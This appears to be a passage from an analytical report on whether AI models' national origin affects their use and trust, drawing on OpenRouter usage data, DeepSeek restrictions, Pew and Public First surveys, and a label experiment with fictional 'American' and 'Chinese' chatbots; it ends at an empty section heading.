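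OpenRouter's traffic gives a better view of what developers do with models. This American marketplace gives them access to models from dozens of companies through one connection, so they can switch easily. It measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026. Six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models handled 19 trillion. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was among the top nine.

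American companies also used Chinese models more. According to 许's article *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Chinese models handled 4.5% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in the first half of 2025. From 8 February 2026 the share was above 30% every week, and it had reached as high as 46%. By mid-July it had risen to a record 58%, according to Fortune (2026).

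Price seems to be the main reason people and firms use foreign models. An OpenRouter analyst said Chinese open models were 60% to 90% cheaper than the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lindy, an American AI start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, and its chief executive expected the switch to save millions of dollars within months.

Another possible reason is that American models had become harder to get. The US government limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 vetted organisations, and Forkast argues that companies turned to Chinese models partly to get around such limits. The limits may have added to the summer peak, but the Chinese share had passed 30% months earlier. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were moving to cheaper Chinese models before Moonshot AI released its much-discussed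 Kimi K3 in July.

But token counts exaggerate the shift. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79% of November's tokens to agents, which send their instructions and earlier work back to the model at every step. In October an average agent request was about 24 times as long as a human one, so a few busy agents can use more tokens than thousands of people. Open-weight models handled 78% of tokens in the week of 23 November, but closed models, most of them American, still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Customers therefore seem to use cheap models for bulk work and pay much more for a smaller amount of harder work.

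OpenRouter's customers are also probably more willing than most to switch suppliers. A company that is content with one American supplier can buy from it directly, in which case its usage does not appear in OpenRouter's data.

### Whether use follows political alignment

If people chose models by political camp, DeepSeek should do best in countries close to China and worst among American allies. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated DeepSeek's share by country in the second half of 2025, and at first sight the estimates fit that pattern.

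| Place | Access to American chatbots | DeepSeek's estimated position |
|---|---|---|
| China | Blocked or not on offer | 89% share |
| Belarus, Cuba, Russia | Restricted | 56%, 49% and 43% shares |
| Africa | On offer in most countries | Two to four times the use in other regions |
| North America and Europe | Full access, many rivals | Low |
| Israel, South Korea | Full access, strong rivals | Minimal |

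DeepSeek's highest shares are all in countries where American companies withhold their services or the state limits foreign technology. Someone in Minsk who would prefer ChatGPT cannot easily use it, so their use of DeepSeek reveals little about their politics. Belarus and Cuba also have low AI adoption (ClickOrlando, 2026), so DeepSeek has a large share of a small market there.

African countries make a better test, because American chatbots are available in most of them and many of their governments have close ties with China. DeepSeek does better there, but it also has practical advantages. Its chatbot is free, so users don't need a credit card, and its app is the default on many phones made by Huawei and other Chinese companies. Microsoft credits Huawei and DeepSeek with promoting the service through partnerships and telecom companies. This partly supports the politicising claim, since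 a government that wants influence benefits from such deals. But Microsoft sells competing AI products, and the same deals would make commercial sense for a company with no political aims.

Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own software, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. They are therefore likely to be least reliable where few people use Windows computers, including much of Africa. Its later reports are less useful here because they count use of any generative AI product. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) gives the United Arab Emirates the highest rate, 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64. The worldwide rate reached 18.8% in the second quarter, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

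Wang and Siler-Evans tried to separate the possible causes. Chinese services had more than 10% of visits in 30 countries and more than 20% in 11, and they gained most in developing countries and in those with close political and economic ties to China. The two researchers then examined price, language and diplomacy:

- Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, but most chatbot users are on a free plan and never see a price.
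- American models used to support more languages, but Chinese developers have almost closed the gap.
- China announces AI cooperation with more countries than the United States does, and does so earlier and more often. The researchers doubted that an embassy's announcements affect which chatbot an ordinary person opens.

They concluded that none of the three explained much, and that American companies led because they came first and had better models. This does not quite settle the question of alignment, because diplomatic announcements measure how hard a government is pushing, and people may feel close to China or hostile to the United States without ever hearing of them. National income also complicates the question, since many of China's closer partners are poor, and the World Bank paper found that 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.7% in low-income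 ones.

American companies' choice of models is harder to explain by political alignment. Their government treats China as its main rival, yet they sent about half their OpenRouter traffic to Chinese models, while ordinary users in the West stayed with American chatbots. The obvious difference between the two groups is that companies pay by the token and most chatbot users pay nothing. Where politics seems to affect which models people use, availability, price and phone defaults usually explain the choice at least as well, although nobody has yet cleanly separated these effects.

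Hugging Face does find that developers tend to use models made in their own region, which it attributes to language and similar technical needs. A Korean developer, for example, may prefer a Korean model because it writes better Korean rather than out of patriotism.

### Products built on another country's weights

Some people use a foreign model without knowing it. A company can take an open-weight model, train it further, rename it and sell access to it, and customers see only the new name. Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or more than 200,000 if every model that mentions Qwen in its tags is included. These counts cover only models that someone uploaded and labelled, so they miss those that companies keep on their own servers.

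Cursor, the American coding tool, is the best-documented example. In March 2026 it presented Composer 2 as its own new model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that the launch materials did not name Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open-weight model Cursor had started from. On 20 March, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. Dataconomy reports that Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, congratulated Cursor and said the use was part of an "authorized commercial partnership" with Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, called leaving Kimi out of the announcement "a miss".

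So Cursor had permission, and the complaint was that it had not told its customers. There are no public figures on how many left when they found out. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, used the same Kimi base and rivalled leading American models at a fraction of the price. If large customers had objected strongly to the Chinese base, Cursor would have had good reason to replace it.

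Rakuten's Japanese model is a similar case. Users discovered within a day that it was built on DeepSeek. Governments can be more open about using a foreign base. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, that was built on Qwen and had Qwen in its name. Earlier versions had used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, so a publicly funded programme had moved from American bases to a Chinese one much as a private developer would. The developers of Uganda's Sunflower also accepted Qwen's Chinese origin from the start, but the model's answers about China later put them off.

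In mid-2025, by contrast, South Korea's government chose five groups, including LG and Naver, to produce competitive domestic models. Hugging Face also reports that Western organisations increasingly want commercially usable alternatives to Chinese open models. These organisations care about a model's origin as well as its price and performance.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Most official restrictions on a model because of its origin have concerned DeepSeek's hosted service, which sends users' data to China. They came soon after R1 made the company famous:

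- **Italy:** On 30 January 2025 the data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after finding its answers about what it collected inadequate.
- **United States:** Texas barred the app from state government devices on 31 January 2025, and other states and some federal bodies took similar steps.
- **Australia:** On 4 February 2025 the government banned DeepSeek products from its devices and cited an unacceptable security risk.
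- **South Korea:** In mid-February 2025 the privacy regulator had new downloads suspended because the app did not fully comply with Korean privacy law. Downloads resumed on 28 April.
- **Germany:** In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent personal data to China.

Companies did the same on a smaller scale. ClickOrlando reports that Microsoft banned its employees from using DeepSeek in 2025. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a US Senate hearing that May that the reasons were data going to China and answers shaped by "Chinese propaganda". The governments listed above gave only privacy and security as their reasons.

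There is little evidence that these measures affected use outside government. Chinese chatbots' share of visits fell from 13% to about 7% in the months when the measures appeared, but the fall was worldwide, and a handful of national measures can hardly explain that. Curiosity about the much-publicised DeepSeek app probably wore off. In South Korea, DeepSeek's uptake was minimal in late 2025, months after downloads had resumed, and Microsoft attributes this to strong alternatives. ChatGPT was growing quickly there at the time, helped by much better Korean.

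American companies on OpenRouter sent about seven times as large a share of their tokens to Chinese models in February 2026 as in the first half of 2025, when the bans appeared. The bans covered official devices and DeepSeek's own app, so these companies could still use Chinese models. A company can use DeepSeek's open-weight model on an American server without DeepSeek receiving the data. The restrictions therefore kept some people from using the hosted service but did little to limit use of the model itself.

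### What usage can and cannot show

Economists treat a choice as evidence of what people value, provided they could have chosen something else. OpenRouter's American customers had many American models to choose from and mostly knew which model they were selecting, yet they sent a large share of their work to cheaper Chinese ones. For that work, the lower price outweighed any concern about country of origin. They also changed models quickly, so the usage records give little support to the prediction that wide use would lock customers in.

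Many people who use a foreign chatbot did not decide to disregard its origin. A phone maker may have installed the app, or their country may have had no access to the alternatives. Cursor's customers could not consider Kimi's origin until somebody told them about it.

Even buyers who choose a model freely may not think it neutral. They can distrust a model and still use it for work where a political slant would do no harm, such as sorting invoices. They can also limit the risk, as Curacel does by sending its more sensitive work to Western models. On LaunchLemonade, an agent platform for regulated industries, Claude and ChatGPT were still the most used models in mid-2026, although GLM 5.2 had entered the top five. Those customers may have stayed with American models because the models were better, because their compliance departments insisted, or because they distrusted Chinese ones, and usage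 records do not show which reason applied.

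## What surveys say about trust in foreign AI

Usage records cannot show whether a company that pays for a Chinese model also trusts it, or whether someone in Berlin who uses ChatGPT every day trusts OpenAI or the US government. Pollsters have asked people about trust directly, but a respondent may be thinking of the government that regulates a developer, the company itself, the quality of the model, or what happens to the data people type into it. Someone in Nairobi may trust China's government to regulate AI without ever having used DeepSeek.

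### Trust in models by country of origin

Public First, a London consultancy, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and released the results in mid-June 2026. The countries included Canada, Germany, Poland and Singapore, which Zhang and Johnson list among the advanced economies in *AI becomes a top global concern*, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Public First did not poll in China.

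In 11 of the 15 countries surveyed, respondents put China ahead of the United States in AI. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes this as a clear majority in each of the 11. That seems too strong, because Chen (2026), in *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, gives the figure for Canada, Britain and France as "at least 40 per cent", which may only mean that more people chose China than the United States. In Germany, just 23% thought the United States was ahead. Americans disagreed, with 51% choosing their own country and 24% choosing China. The best American models scored a few percentage points higher than the best Chinese ones on standard tests, so many people were probably relying on headlines about cheap, capable Chinese models.

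The order changed when Public First asked whose models people trusted. People trusted models from their own country most, followed by those from Japan, with a net score of +22, and the United States, with +16. China came tenth with −8. The net score is the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them, so it doesn't show how many people hold each view. A score of −8 could mean that 10% trust Chinese models and 18% distrust them, or that 40% trust them and 48% distrust them. The Next Web reports both strong trust and strong distrust of China, which fits the second case better.

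The survey had no Chinese respondents, which lowered China's score, but not by enough to explain the gap. If Public First had added China as a sixteenth country with equal weight, and Chinese people had given their own models a very generous +80, China's overall score would have risen only to about −2.5.

Japan's first place is hard to explain by experience, because no Japanese chatbot appears among the leading services in the usage figures and few people outside Japan can have used one. Few Nigerians can have used a Nigerian model either. People asked about a Japanese model are probably answering partly about Japan. In the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026), about nine in ten Australians trusted Japan at least somewhat to act responsibly in the world, compared with about three in ten for the United States and a quarter for China. If much of the trust in a country's AI comes from regard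 for the country, a model can have a good reputation before anyone has tried it. Rakuten's model would have benefited from this while it looked Japanese, before users found that it was based on DeepSeek.

Among non-Americans, 19% said they did not trust American models. A net trust score of +16 would imply that roughly 35% trusted them and nearly half gave no clear answer. This estimate is crude because the net score may include Americans. Most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

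### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked a different question, which is whether people trust the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and is based on interviews conducted between 8 January and 26 April 2025. During that period, DeepSeek became famous and President Trump began his second term.

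Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The median for distrust was 34% for the EU, 48% for the United States and 60% for China. The EU's lead partly reflects the sample, since nine of the countries were members. But a median of 48% trusted it outside the EU, still more than trusted the United States or China.

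Countries varied widely around these medians. Only 7% of Japanese adults and 13% of Americans trusted China to regulate AI, while in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia more people trusted China than distrusted it. At least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States to do so. In 14 countries, including most of the European ones, people broadly distrusted the United States.

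People's general opinion of each power predicts much of this trust. The table gives Pew's examples. The same pattern held for China in all 25 countries and for the United States in the other 24, as Pew did not make the comparison within the United States.

| Power | Country polled | Trust among people who like that power | Trust among people who dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Turkey | 57% | 12% |
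| China | Turkey | 55% | 21% |
| European Union | Poland | 61% | 17% |

This is weaker evidence than it looks that AI keeps its national identity, because the question names a government and asks about its competence. Anyone who dislikes the Chinese government has good reason to doubt it as a regulator, whatever they think of DeepSeek's answers about cooking or code. The party divisions support this reading. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, but only 15% on the left did. Respondents were judging the US government, since it's unlikely that left-wing Australians use ChatGPT so much less.

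Pew returned to the subject in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike, Fagan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 37 countries and includes a chapter on trust in the three powers. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) gives the medians from that chapter as 43% for China, 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. China's state broadcaster quickly publicised the result in CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026).

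The 43% figure and the 27% figure from 2025 describe different countries, so they are not evidence that trust in China rose sharply in a year. The News International reports that the medians come from seven middle-income countries, and it names Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and the West Bank and East Jerusalem as places where people preferred China. Pew did not poll any of these on AI in 2025. CGTN says the comparison covered 12 countries and regions, but both counts are far below 37.

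Pew Research Center probably asked its 2026 question about regulators in only 12 places because those were the ones missing from its 2025 study of AI. When it measured general opinion of China and the United States in 36 countries in early 2026, exactly 12 had been absent from that study: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. If Pew asked about regulators only in these places, it did not ask the question in any country in both years, and the apparent drop in trust in the EU, from 53% to 34%, comes from replacing countries such as Germany and the Netherlands with countries such as Bangladesh and Peru.

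Some separate evidence suggests that the change is real. Moira Fagan, a senior researcher at Pew, told Euronews Next that favourable views of China had risen in many middle-income countries over the past year, and she thought this probably contributed to trust in China as a regulator. That would be a change in how people see the Chinese state. The medians don't show whether it came from trade, from disappointment with the United States or partly from Chinese AI products.

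### Trust in companies and in how they handle data

Trust in AI companies is low even in their home country. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 49% used chatbots, but 59% distrusted companies on AI and 67% distrusted the government to regulate it. So a German's distrust of an American model may be partly unrelated to its being American. To isolate the effect of a model being foreign, a pollster would have to ask the same person about a German model too. Public First collected ratings of domestic models, and people rated those higher.

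Small changes in wording can also change survey results a lot. In Pew's 2025 survey, 44% of Americans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to do so, compared with an average of 54% across the countries surveyed and 81% in Singapore. Republicans and Democrats may both feel warmer towards "the U.S." than towards "the government", but the two polls also differ in their samples and dates. A 13-point gap between two respectable surveys of the same public is a reason to be careful with smaller gaps between countries.

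Morning Consult, an American data company, tracks trust in individual brands. For *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), it asked people in many countries whether they trusted each AI brand "to do the right thing", with answers from "a lot" to "not at all". Respondents can answer this about ChatGPT or DeepSeek without thinking about the country it comes from, so the question measures commercial reputation better than attitudes to that country. Reputation doesn't help the industry much in any case, since Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports that people trust AI's makers even less than they trust AI.

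People answer most consistently on questions about data. More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country. The polling company Ipsos reports in *The British reserve* that only 37% of Britons trust that companies using AI will protect their data. The worry about where data is kept applies to DeepSeek's app but not to a downloaded copy of its model. None of the large surveys separated the two, so some of the distrust of "Chinese models" may be about Chinese servers.

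### Chinese users of DeepSeek and ChatGPT

Chinese people who use both domestic and foreign chatbots can compare them from experience, and two studies from early 2025 describe their views. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) reports a survey of 405 adults in mainland China, conducted between February and April 2025. All had used at least one Chinese and one international AI product in the previous three months. ChatGPT is blocked there, so users typically reach it through a virtual private network or unofficial copies.

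Each person rated both DeepSeek and ChatGPT from 1 to 5. One set of statements measured cognitive trust, including whether the person considers the model reliable and able to handle complex tasks. Another measured affective trust, including whether the person would share feelings and creative ideas with the model and expects it to understand their needs. DeepSeek scored slightly higher than ChatGPT on cognitive trust, 3.58 to 3.50, and led by more on affective trust, 3.44 to 3.18.

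The researchers also measured "institutional trust", meaning trust in the Chinese government's handling of AI. They asked, for example, whether the government really implements its AI policies and whether the officials in charge are trustworthy. The next table gives the estimated ratings for people with fairly low and fairly high trust, defined as one standard deviation below and above the average.

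| Type of trust | Model | Rating when trust in government is low | Rating when it is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | DeepSeek | 3.36 | 3.81 |
| Cognitive | ChatGPT | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Affective | DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 |
| Affective | ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that people see AI through an "institutional prism", in which confidence in the state becomes confidence in its domestic technology. The ratings support this, since people who trusted the government rated DeepSeek much higher, and the gap between the two models was widest among them.

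People who trusted the Chinese government also rated ChatGPT higher than people with little trust in it did, so their loyalty to DeepSeek did not come with hostility to its American rival. People with little trust in the government rated the two about equally, although the theory suggests they might prefer ChatGPT as the independent alternative. Part of the pattern may be that some people are more trusting of everything and trust the home product even more.

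The survey also took place only once, at the height of excitement about DeepSeek, so it cannot show whether trust in the government came first. The sample leans towards students, although non-students gave similar ratings. DeepSeek and ChatGPT differ in more than nationality. DeepSeek may write more natural Chinese, and people can open it without a workaround, so a person who finds ChatGPT less understanding might be reacting to a slow connection.

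For *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang interviewed 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools such as Doubao, DeepSeek and ERNIE Bot, but they rarely gave technical reasons. A teacher in her forties said that choosing Doubao felt "like supporting our own team". An office worker in her thirties said that if something went wrong with her data in China, she could seek protection as a citizen, but if it leaked to the United States, she wouldn't know whom to call.

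Some of the same people reversed their preference when the subject was political. A graduate student used DeepSeek because she suspected that ChatGPT's data might go straight to the American government. When she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT, because the Chinese government would not see what she wrote. A lawyer said that when he asked about the government's shortcomings, a Chinese model gave stock answers that named no real flaws, while ChatGPT offered several specific criticisms.

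A model's nationality mattered to these users, but its effect depended on the task. ChatGPT's foreign origin made them more wary of giving it company files but more comfortable using it to criticise the authorities. The sample of twenty people in one rich city, recruited through community contacts and an online call, is enough to show that such reasoning exists but not how common it is. A survey that asked only "Do you trust this model?" would miss it, because the graduate student, for example, would have to average two opposite judgments.

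### Whether trust grows with use

If wide use makes a model politically neutral, regular users' trust in it should stop following their opinion of its home country. Testing that properly would require asking the same people repeatedly how much they use the model, whether they trust it, and what they think of that country. None of these surveys did all of this, but some weaker tests are possible.

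Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa are three of the four countries in Pew's 2025 survey where more people trusted China to regulate AI than distrusted it. DeepSeek was unusually popular in Africa by late 2025, but Pew interviewed people before most of that use could have built up. Majorities in Kenya and Nigeria also trusted the United States and the EU to regulate AI. DeepSeek cannot explain their trust in the EU, so people there may be readier to trust foreign regulators, or more enthusiastic about AI. Pew found that people who were more excited than concerned about AI tended to trust all of these powers more. In Brazil, 58% of the excited trusted the United States as a regulator, against 30% of the concerned.

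American chatbots dominate in Europe, yet most of the European publics Pew surveyed distrusted the United States to regulate AI. This is some evidence against the idea that familiarity with ChatGPT softens attitudes to Washington. It is weaker evidence against the narrower idea that Europeans no longer think of ChatGPT as American, because Pew's question prompted them to think about the United States.

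Trust can also be compared by age, since younger adults tend to use chatbots more. In 19 of Pew's 25 countries, people under 35 trusted China to regulate AI more than people over 50 did. The gap was especially wide in Spain, at 54% to 21%. But younger people in most countries also like China more in general, and in several of the 19, older people were more likely to say they were unsure, which explains some of the difference. Younger people trusted the United States more than older people did in only 10 countries, although American chatbots are much more popular than Chinese ones.

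There is little evidence on how trust has changed over time, and most of it concerns AI in general. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people worldwide who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who say these products make them nervous rose to 52%. In Britain, Ipsos found that the share who see more benefits fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026, even as far more people took up chatbots. Public First found a similar decline among Britons aged 18 to 24, whose net positive feeling about AI dropped from 62% to 46% over the same years. These figures don't show whether Britons came to care less about which country a model was from.

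Huang and colleagues come closest to the right test, because everyone in their sample had used both domestic and foreign models. People who thought better of their own government still tended to trust its domestic model more, which fits the politicising claim better. However, three months is a short period of use. Huang and colleagues also asked users about their own government but not the American one, so the study cannot show whether attitudes to the American government affected trust in ChatGPT.

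### Interviews before and after 12 June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which might have reminded foreign users where their model came from. Almost all the interviews on trust took place before then.

| Survey | When people answered | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai interviews | January to March 2025 | Chinese and foreign chatbots |
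| Pew, 25 countries | January to April 2025 | Governments as regulators |
| Huang and colleagues | February to April 2025 | DeepSeek and ChatGPT |
| Morning Consult | Mainly up to 30 April 2026 | AI brands |
| Pew, 37 countries | February to June 2026 | Views of AI, with governments as regulators in some places |
| Public First | Almost certainly before 12 June 2026 | Which country leads, and whose models to trust |
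| Pew, United States only | 22 to 28 June 2026 | Which country leads |

Public First probably polled people before the withdrawal, though this is inferred from the publication date. POLITICO's *People around the world see a winner on AI* (2026) appeared on 15 June, three days after the withdrawal, which is too little time to poll 18,000 people and write up the answers.

The timing of Pew's 37-country survey is less clear because its interviews ran into June. Pew's general survey of 36 countries outside the United States ended on 13 May with 42,151 people. Adding an American sample would bring the total to 37 countries and could account for the 50,000 or more people in the AI report. If the two reports share their interviews, as seems likely from these totals, everyone outside the United States answered a month before the withdrawal, and only Americans could have answered in June.

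Only one survey was certainly conducted after the withdrawal, a Pew Research Center poll of American adults in the last full week of June. It covered the contest with China, not trust in anyone's models. *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals* (Seth, 2026) reports that more than a third of Americans named China as the world leader in AI. That is higher than the 24% in Public First's slightly earlier poll, but the two polls used different questions and panels, so the withdrawal may have had nothing to do with the difference. Pew did not survey Anthropic's customers abroad, who had the most reason to change their minds.

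## What experiments find when only the country label changes

Polls don't separate reactions to a model's nationality from reactions to its quality and handling of data, so researchers also run experiments. They show everyone the same product, tell each person it comes from a randomly chosen country, and compare the reactions.

### The country-of-origin effect

Marketing researchers were testing country labels on consumer goods decades before chatbots existed. They use the term "country-of-origin effect" for the change in people's judgment of a product when they learn where it comes from. *Brand Origin Identification by Consumers* (Balabanis and Diamantopoulos, 2008) defines a brand's origin as the country where the company behind it has its headquarters. By this definition, Nike is an American brand even though it makes none of its products in the United States, and a Chinese company's model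 is still Chinese when it runs on a server in Virginia.

The country label can have a large effect. In pooled estimates from the 1990s, it accounts for about 30% of the variation in people's ratings of quality and reliability. The effect is larger when people read a description of a product than when they have the product in front of them, and larger when the country is all they learn about it. *A review and meta-analysis of country-of-origin research* (Verlegh and Steenkamp, 1999) found that origin affected perceived quality more than it affected people's attitude to the product or their intention to buy it. Pooled results also show a weaker effect after the main wave of globalisation, as the neutralising claim would predict. However, *Country-of-origin image and consumer brand evaluation*, a more recent review, quotes the judgment that there is "little consensus among academics" on how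 large these effects are.

Outside the laboratory, many buyers don't know where a brand comes from. *Brand origin recognition accuracy* (Samiee, Shimp and Sharma, 2005) tested Americans on 84 brands. On average, participants identified the right country for 22% of the foreign brands and 49% of the American ones. They guessed largely from the language a name seemed to belong to, which companies can exploit. The British electronics maker Alba, for instance, had a brand with the Japanese-sounding name Hinari. Balabanis and Diamantopoulos found that British consumers were also poor at identifying where brands came from, and that getting the country wrong changed their opinion of some brands but not others.

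Samiee, Shimp and Sharma concluded that earlier research had exaggerated the importance of a product's origin, because experimenters tell participants the country, while shoppers usually have to know it or look for it. Label experiments on AI probably overstate the effect of a model's origin in ordinary use for the same reason, since they draw people's attention to the origin just before measuring their reactions.

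### A debate with an "American" or "Chinese" chatbot

The most detailed label experiment on a chatbot comes from Norway. For *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) recruited American adults in April 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant received at random either a political statement, "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security", or a non-political one, "Social Media Makes People Stupid". Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 in steps of 20, so nobody could choose a neutral 50.

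They then read a short introduction to a new AI model, either DiscoveryAI from an American company or ZhengheAI from a Chinese one. The text was otherwise identical and presented the model as a triumph of American or Chinese innovation. Participants rated how much they trusted the model and debated the statement with it for three rounds, writing at least ten words each time. Both models were fictitious, and all participants were talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against whatever the participant believed.

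After the debate, participants rated the statement again, judged how objective the model had been, and had to recall its name and country. Liu and colleagues excluded 40 people who failed this memory check, leaving 403.

The researchers converted every score into agreement with the chatbot's side so that they could combine people who had started on opposite sides. Average agreement rose from 25.4 before the debate to 35.8 after it, a little over half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.59). Some of the rise may be noise, because everyone began on the side opposite the chatbot, so careless or wavering answers would tend to move scores towards its side, and no comparison group skipped the debate. But in the transcripts, participants conceded points about three times as often in later rounds as in the first, which suggests that some of the persuasion was real.

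The label made no detectable difference to how far people moved. The label may not matter, or the experiment may have been too small to detect its effect. Liu and colleagues used two methods to distinguish these possibilities.

One was the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the results. It was about 12 in favour of no effect, meaning the results were about 12 times as likely if the label did nothing as if it did something. If the two hypotheses were equally plausible beforehand, the chance of no effect is now about 92%. Liu and colleagues calculated the factor with a shortcut that assumes little about how big an effect would be, which tends to favour "no effect" over "a small effect".

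The other method was an equivalence test. Researchers choose the smallest difference they would care about or could reliably detect, then check whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. Liu and colleagues chose 0.28 standard deviations, which is about five points on the 100-point scale, or half the average shift. The data ruled out a difference of that size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a Chinese label did not halve the chatbot's persuasiveness, but the test was not designed to rule out a smaller loss, such as a quarter.

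Liu and colleagues applied the same methods to other outcomes. They treat a Bayes factor above 3 as moderate evidence for no effect and one above 10 as strong evidence.

| Outcome compared between the two labels | Bayes factor for no effect | Does the equivalence test rule out a gap of 0.28? |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement, everyone | 12.0 | Yes |
| Change in agreement, social media topic | 14.1 | Too few people to tell |
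| Change in agreement, surveillance topic | 3.5 | Too few people to tell |
| Shift in the views people expressed while debating | 20.1 | Yes |
| Points conceded to the chatbot | 18.4 | Yes |
| Counter-arguments | 1.5 | No |
| Trust in the model's competence, before the debate | 20.1 | Yes |
| Perceived objectivity, after the debate | 9.0 | Narrowly not |

The rows on what people wrote come from another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, which scored each message without information about the label. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, in almost equal proportions under the two labels. Participants offered slightly fewer counter-arguments to the "Chinese" model. Liu and colleagues had predicted the opposite, but the difference is no longer statistically significant once they correct for the number of comparisons they made.

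### Trust in competence and trust in intentions

The label's one effect was that, before the debate, participants who read about ZhengheAI reported 0.26 standard deviations less of what Liu and colleagues call human-like trust. This covers goodwill and integrity, such as whether the model was likely to care about people's well-being. Trust in the model's competence, meaning whether it works well, was nearly identical under both labels.

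This differs from the usual pattern for consumer goods, where a foreign label mainly affects perceived quality. Chinese AI had a strong technical reputation by April 2026, and in most of the countries Public First polled, more people thought China was ahead than thought the United States was. An American had little reason to think a Chinese chatbot would perform poorly, but could still wonder whose interests it served.

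Chinese users show a similar split in the other direction. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, DeepSeek's lead over ChatGPT was about three times as large on emotional trust as on trust in competence. The survey didn't assign country labels at random, so it is weaker evidence than the American experiment. The graduate student in Melbourne Asia Review who worried about where her data went still called ChatGPT "powerful".

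People can therefore use a system, and even change their minds because of it, while doubting its intentions. Americans made DeepSeek's chatbot the most downloaded app in both main app stores soon after R1 appeared, although they want their own country to lead in AI, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*. This supports the neutralising claim, since country of origin seems to matter less once people are using a product, but it also worries those who fear foreign influence. Liu and colleagues conclude that labels of origin alone may be weak protection against influence operations that use chatbots, because participants who knew they were talking to a "Chinese" system still moved towards its position.

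Labeling the author as an AI seems to have just as little effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested messages about public policy on 1,601 Americans. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points whether the label credited an AI or a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. Together, the two experiments suggest that people respond mostly to the argument when they have one in front of them.

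However, some sources become less persuasive when people suspect their motives. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot persuades less when people think it favours a political party. Liu and colleagues contrast this with their own result and suggest that Americans may feel more immediate hostility towards the other party than towards China.

The researchers also tested whether national pride would make people resist the Chinese model. Collective narcissism is an inflated pride in one's own group, combined with sensitivity to criticism of it. People who scored high on it changed their minds less, but they resisted the "American" chatbot as much as the "Chinese" one. Any patriotic reaction to the Chinese label should have been strongest in this group, so this result makes a hidden backlash less likely.

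Among people who discussed surveillance with the model labelled Chinese, those who trusted its competence moved further towards its position, while those who trusted its goodwill and integrity moved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that someone who sees a foreign chatbot as sincere may also see it as sincerely loyal to its makers, and so become more guarded. They found this pattern after their main prediction had failed and while comparing four groups on several measures, so it may well be due to chance.

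### How far the American result extends

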